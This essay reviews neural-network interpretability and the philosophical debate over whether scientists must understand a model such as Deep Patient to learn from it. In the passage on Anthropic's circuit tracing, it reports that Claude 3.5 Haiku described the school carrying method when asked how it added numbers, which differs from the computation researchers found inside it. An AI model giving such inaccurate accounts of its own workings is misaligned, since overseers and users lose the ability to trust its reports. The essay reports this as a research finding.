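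However, the objection doesn't depend on how well zip compresses. Requential coding is much more efficient, and its output is a list of numbers that means nothing to a reader. Wilkenfeld can reply that neither the zip file nor this list is a kernel in his sense, because nobody can use it mentally to answer questions. But then his account depends largely on whether people can use a description, and the description's length matters mainly because people have limited memories.

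Another comment on the post shows what a useful description adds. It considers a small table of weights:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.587785 | −0.809017 |
| 0.809017 | 0.587785 |

The table rotates any point by 54 degrees around the origin (the 36 in the comment is a mistake). "Rotate by 54 degrees" is shorter than the four numbers, and it lets us predict that 20 applications will return every point to where it started, because 20 × 54 = 1,080 degrees, which is three full turns. A zip file of the same numbers might also be short, but nobody could make that prediction by looking at it.

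### What a description needs besides brevity

The post suggests that a useful description should be locally decodable, meaning we can answer a question about one part of the network by reading only a small part of the description. To learn one fact from a zip file, we generally have to unpack everything before it. With a prequential or requential code, we have to repeat the training.

The post adds that such descriptions may have to be very long. It is known that if a locally decodable code lets a reader recover any bit of a message from only two bits of the code, its length must grow exponentially with the length of the message. But these codes also have to work when some of their bits are wrong. Without that requirement, one could list the bits of the message and look up any of them directly, with no added length. This result therefore gives no strong reason to think that brevity and easy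 access conflict in explanations of networks.

Looking up individual weights is not enough, because people want to know what the network does. A commenter suggests that a description should be compositional, so that someone can understand its parts separately and work out how they behave together. Software has this property when a programmer can use the factorial routine without reading its code. Each hidden unit in the digit network has an exact formula, but knowing each formula separately does not tell us how the network will treat a badly written 4.

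Philosophers have described similar requirements for understanding in general. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Wilkenfeld ties understanding to the ability to manipulate a mental representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, but the things people understand seem to be more interconnected. *Compressing Graphs* combines this idea with compression by proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a graph that people can compress.

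A description of a network also has to include where it applies and how often it fails. Charton's rule for greatest common divisors was unusually complete, with a stated range of numbers and an exception rate of about one in a thousand. "The model recognises cats" is shorter but doesn't specify what the model does with drawings, kittens in the dark or images altered by an attacker.

### What researchers have recovered from large models

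Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. With such a language, programmers could write a good image classifier without training it. When they wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed networks.

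Nick Cammarata and colleagues came close to such a language for one small part of an ImageNet classifier in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They worked out how a group of units detects curves, then wrote the weights for replacement units by hand. This shows that parts of an image model can be described briefly enough for people to use the description, but curves are among the simplest things such a model detects.

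In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three language models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds round while moving forward. The models add these numbers by a method like the clock method in the small networks. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had instead found, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), that similar models use many separate rules of thumb. For example, some units respond when the answer falls within a certain range.

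Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a set of 30 million features to replace parts of the model. Each feature is active for only a few inputs, which makes it easier to say what it responds to. They then traced how the features influence one another when the model answers a particular question.

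For 36 + 59, the researchers found two sets of features working in parallel in the model. One set gives a rough total of about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its output described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what they had found inside it.

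Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the method captures only some of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper, reports that a replacement for a smaller language model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The method also takes as given the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on the others.

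In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later explained how the same model also predicts when to start a new line in text with lines of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along one curve and the line width as a position along another. Attention compares the two positions to estimate how much room is left, and the model then combines this estimate with the length of the next word. The curves resemble the circles in the addition networks, although nobody trained this model specifically to count.

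In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models easier to explain by forcing nearly all the weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the models on computer code and then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a particular task by itself.

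One task was to close a Python string with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Two units in the first layer detect a quotation mark and identify its kind. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one. The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced the outputs of everything outside this small circuit with average values.

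An account of another circuit led to a successful prediction. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. A list of parameters does not give a reader this kind of knowledge, which covers inputs that nobody has run.

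When sparse and ordinary models predicted equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and were far less capable than commercial language models. The researchers also chose about 20 simple tasks for the comparison, so the circuits explain only a small part of what even the sparse models do.

Nobody has combined such accounts into a description of a whole large model. The methods for adding, counting characters and closing quotations are short because the tasks have short rules. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about balloons, a complete account would also need a vast number of facts that do not follow from any rule. People could look up these facts but could not learn them all.

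## A disease-prediction model: whether one must know the function to learn from it

Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a large network even if nobody ever finds a short description of its function. The factorial routine is only a step in her argument. Her main example is Deep Patient, a neural network that Riccardo Miotto and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 patients.

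### Predicting disease from medical records

Deep Patient condenses a patient's record into a shorter list of numbers, which a program can use to predict diseases. Miotto and colleagues tested the predictions on 76,214 patients who had at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and at least one new diagnosis in 2014. The test covered 78 conditions, including severe diabetes, certain cancers and schizophrenia, which doctors can find hard to predict.

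Sullivan reports that the model increased predictive accuracy by 15 per cent, but does not give the baseline accuracy. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high for rare conditions. If 2 per cent of patients develop a condition, a program that predicts it for nobody is right 98 per cent of the time. A more informative measure is how often the model gives a higher risk to a patient who developed the condition than to one who did not, which would be 50 per cent for guessing.

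People know even less about the target function here than they do for handwritten digits. A reader can name the digit in an image, but no doctor can tell from a record which diseases the patient will have next year. There may not be a right answer for each record, because two patients with identical records can develop different diseases. The best possible function would then give a probability for each disease, which nobody can check against a single patient's outcome. The learned function is no easier to know. Joel Dudley, one of the model's builders, said that his team could build such models without knowing how they work.

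### Schelling's model and link uncertainty

Sullivan accepts that scientists cannot yet use Deep Patient to explain why people develop particular diseases, but she blames link uncertainty, not the network's opacity. She introduces link uncertainty with Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. In the version she describes, a person moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own kind, and this continues until nobody wants to move. A person with eight neighbours stays if three are of the same kind (37.5 per cent) but moves if only two are (25 per cent). The board ends up segregated even though everyone would be content in a local minority.

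Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could produce segregation. His model gives what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could happen. A how-actually explanation describes how it did happen, so one based on these preferences needs evidence that they influence where people in real cities move. Researchers tested this only years later and found limited evidence for it. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, although its rule would have been just as easy to understand.

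Knowing more about how Schelling's model runs would not have helped people learn from it. He moved coins on a board by hand, and later researchers wrote programs in many languages. The moves differ from run to run, and nobody can predict the final pattern in detail, but what people learn about segregation does not depend on where a particular coin went.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares Deep Patient with two other networks that are about as opaque. One of them classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low. Doctors can therefore use the model to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy. The training photographs showed mostly white skin, which limits which patients this applies to.

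Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the other network to identify people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also picked up on grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is so high that the model gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

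Deep Patient falls between these two. It was poor at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Miotto and colleagues suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that the number of tests in a record does not distinguish the patients who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Without looking inside the network, researchers could use clinical trials, long-term studies and other statistical models to establish which of its patterns reflect the development of disease.

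Users also know how the builders trained the network and how well it did in tests. This knowledge has a firm statistical basis. Suppose the test patients played no part in training and are a random sample of the population in which doctors will use the model. Then its measured accuracy for any one condition has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 76,214)) ≈ 0.005

of its true accuracy, which is half a percentage point. The margin is the same for a network with a billion parameters as for a one-line rule.

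Räz and Beisbart agree that link uncertainty limits understanding, but object that Sullivan's three networks cannot show that opacity is harmless, because all three are opaque. A better test would compare a readable model with an opaque one that has the same link to the world.

### What saliency maps reveal

Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, which can show whether an image classifier uses sensible features. For example, a map can reveal that a classifier of dogs and wolves is responding to snow in the background.

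The simplest kind of saliency map shows how fast the score for a class changes as each pixel changes. For the digit network described earlier, the value for pixel i and digit k is

∂zₖ/∂xᵢ = the sum of vₖ,ⱼ × wⱼ,ᵢ over all hidden units j that are on

Räz and Beisbart object that this describes the function only near one image. If a change to the image switches a hidden unit on or off, the sum contains different terms. A map can also miss important pixels in the image itself. Suppose a score is 10 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and both pixels are at 0.7. The unit is off, so the map is blank, but raising both pixels to 1 increases the score from 0 to 5.

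Researchers could collect maps for many images, but Räz and Beisbart think it might take a huge number to work out how the network behaves in general. They also cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several mapping methods. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers or trains the network on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods produced similar maps anyway, though the simple method described above passed the tests.

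Saliency maps are therefore more useful for finding faults in a model than for confirming that it is good. If a map highlights snow, that is a reason to reject the wolf classifier. But if it highlights the animal, we still don't know how the classifier uses those pixels, or whether it will do the same with the next photograph.

### Networks that can memorise random labels

Räz and Beisbart also argue that nobody fully understands why trained networks do well on new data. They rely on an experiment in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who gave the training images in standard collections random labels, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks still learned to give every training image its assigned label, but they did no better than guessing on new images, because random labels contain no pattern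 to learn. Networks of the same design trained on the correct labels classified most new images correctly.

This result undermined a standard explanation of success on new data, which depends on how well a type of model can fit random labels. If the two possible labels are +1 and −1, the measure R is the average correlation between random labels and the answers of whichever model of that type fits them best. It is near 0 for very inflexible models and 1 for models that can fit anything. A theorem states that, with high probability,

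error rate on new data ≤ error rate on training data + R + a small term that shrinks as the data grow

If R is 0.05, a model that makes no mistakes in training will make few on new data. But the networks in the experiment could fit any labels, so R is about 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100 per cent.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reviews later work on a phenomenon called double descent. As networks get larger, their error on new data first falls, then rises until they are just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. A likely reason for the second fall is that training favours simple functions among the many that fit the examples. The compression results described earlier also suggest this, since networks can help to compress real labels but not random ones. In 2021, however, Zhang and colleagues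 still considered a full mathematical account a challenge, and a survey by Julius Berner and colleagues reported that most of the progress was on simplified models.

This gap in the theory matters less for a particular model than Räz and Beisbart suggest. The half-point margin for Deep Patient comes from testing the finished model, so it does not depend on any explanation of why networks succeed on new data. The margin would not apply to a hospital with different patients, but neither would a better theorem of the usual kind, which also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

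### Pneumonia and asthma

Räz and Beisbart's example of a model that succeeds for the wrong reasons comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

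The pattern was real. Hospitals considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they often sent them straight to intensive care, and this treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die when given intensive care, 20 per cent would die if sent home, and 10 per cent of other patients die in either case. A model that gives asthma patients a 5 per cent risk is accurate under the existing treatment. But a hospital that used it to send the lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthma patients, who most need to stay.

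Räz and Beisbart think proofs about how well networks do on new data would help to rule out such models. They argue that if a network provably does well even in the worst case, it probably does not rely on misleading correlations. But the asthma pattern would have held for new patients too, as long as hospitals kept treating asthma in the same way. A proof would have exposed the problem only if it also covered changes in treatment.

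Sullivan discusses the same case in her reply to Tamir and Shech. She thinks the network found a real connection in the data, but the data and the model did not represent what the doctors wanted to know. She accepts that such a mismatch can prevent understanding, but suspects that it does not change how opacity relates to understanding.

The case comes close to the comparison missing from Sullivan's argument, since the neural network and the readable rules were learned from the same data. People noticed the problem by reading a rule, which supports Räz and Beisbart. But those people recognised it as a problem because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which is knowledge of the link. A doctor who already suspected the problem could also have tested the neural network for it, without knowing how the network worked, by entering the same record with and without asthma. The readable rule helped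 because people could notice the problem without having thought to test for it.

### Whether link uncertainty is separate from opacity

Räz and Beisbart conclude more generally that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are not independent. They argue that removing link uncertainty usually teaches people something about the model, and that understanding the model better can reduce link uncertainty. If they are right, Sullivan cannot attribute poor understanding to link uncertainty alone.

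However, either can exist without the other. Schelling's rule was completely clear from the start, but for years there was no evidence that it described real cities. Conversely, researchers could randomly assign some hospitals to follow a network's advice and then compare death rates. This would give strong evidence about whether the advice helps patients, even if nobody understood how the network arrives at it.

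Räz and Beisbart are right that evidence about one is often evidence about the other, as the pneumonia case shows. This matters most when a trial would be unethical or too slow, because reading the model may then be the best available way to find a faulty link. But this practical reason to study networks does not imply that everyone who learns from a network has to know its function.

### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

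Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as understanding. Explanatory understanding means understanding why something is the case, such as why a patient developed schizophrenia. Objectual understanding means understanding a subject, such as mental illness, by grasping how its parts are connected. Some of these connections may be purely statistical, so someone who knows which conditions tend to occur together has some objectual understanding, even without knowing why they do.

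Räz and Beisbart consider three things that a network like Deep Patient could offer: accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations, and leads for further research. They accept that networks can provide accurate predictions and useful leads, but neither is an explanation. They are less convinced by Sullivan's claim that Deep Patient offers a how-possibly explanation because it shows how it is possible to predict a range of diseases from medical records. They reply that this is a fact about prediction and not about disease. Deep Patient does not describe a possible cause of schizophrenia in the way that Schelling's model describes a possible cause of segregation.

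Räz and Beisbart's verdict on Sullivan therefore depends on the kind of understanding. They find it plausible that scientists can gain objectual understanding from networks without understanding the networks better than they do now, though they consider this a weak claim. They think the claim is false for explanatory understanding, because scientists would have to know how and why the network reproduces the phenomenon.

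It is fair to hold Sullivan to the stronger standard, since her paper takes explanation to aim at understanding. But in her later reply, she says that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations, and that scientists need further research to establish causes. Neither side thinks Deep Patient explains schizophrenia by itself. They disagree about whether scientists should look inside the network or outside it for what is missing.

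### Later answers

Sullivan replies to Tamir and Shech that how much people need to know beyond a model's goal, including which learned weights they need to know, depends largely on link uncertainty and on the risks of error in the particular case. She adds that her original paper did not try to specify the necessary level of detail. In her view, scientists do not generally need to know the learned function, because a model can lead them to an explanation without being one itself.

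Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), asks for more. He considers someone who uses a network to predict an event and asks when that person understands why it happens. The person needs a correct explanation, a justified acceptance of it, and the ability to reason with it, for instance about what would happen if the circumstances were slightly different. Applied to Deep Patient, the only argument that the network supplies without further study is roughly this:

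- This patient's record contains certain entries.
- Diseases depend on such entries in the way the learned function specifies.
- So this patient will develop diabetes.

The argument predicts diabetes but does not identify a cause, a mechanism or a law of nature. The learned function might contain one of these in disguised form, but users do not usually know whether it does. Beisbart therefore thinks they must know that the network contains an explanation and which one it is. Strong evidence that the network tracks real correlations would not give them this knowledge, so he treats the problem as independent of link uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in his earlier paper with Räz that the two cannot be clearly separated.

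Beisbart also describes a way to learn about causes without knowing how a model works inside. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a data-driven climate model twice, once with human influence on the climate and once without. Only the run with human influence reproduced the observed warming, which suggests that this influence is at least part of the cause. The method works only if the model represents the relationship correctly and no other cause changes along with the one under study. The pneumonia data did not meet the second condition, because patients with asthma also received different treatment.

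In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan overstates how far machine learning models explain anything. Jensen compares them to phenomenological models, which describe how quantities vary together without explaining why. Boyle's law, for example, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and scientists used it long before they could explain it by the motion of molecules. Jensen thinks the main obstacle is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a model has found. If this is right, someone could know Deep Patient's function as completely as the factorial and still not know why the dependencies it has found hold.

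Freeborn asks whether the network itself understands, using a definition that does not require consciousness or language. On this definition, a system understands some property of its subject if it contains a model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject, and can use the model to make predictions without merely memorising examples. People need not be able to read the model. Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", spread over many local patterns instead of a few general principles. This argument does not settle Sullivan's question, since a network could meet the standard without any scientist learning why a disease develops.

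One of Freeborn's experiments shows how much a scientist may have to supply. He trained two versions of a network on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first predicted the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It fitted the observations but did not provide the shape of the orbit. For the second, he assumed from the start that Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and training only had to set quantities such as the period and the eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle). This version gave an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of about 0.093. Beisbart similarly points out that researchers who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network had built Newton's second and third laws into it before training began.
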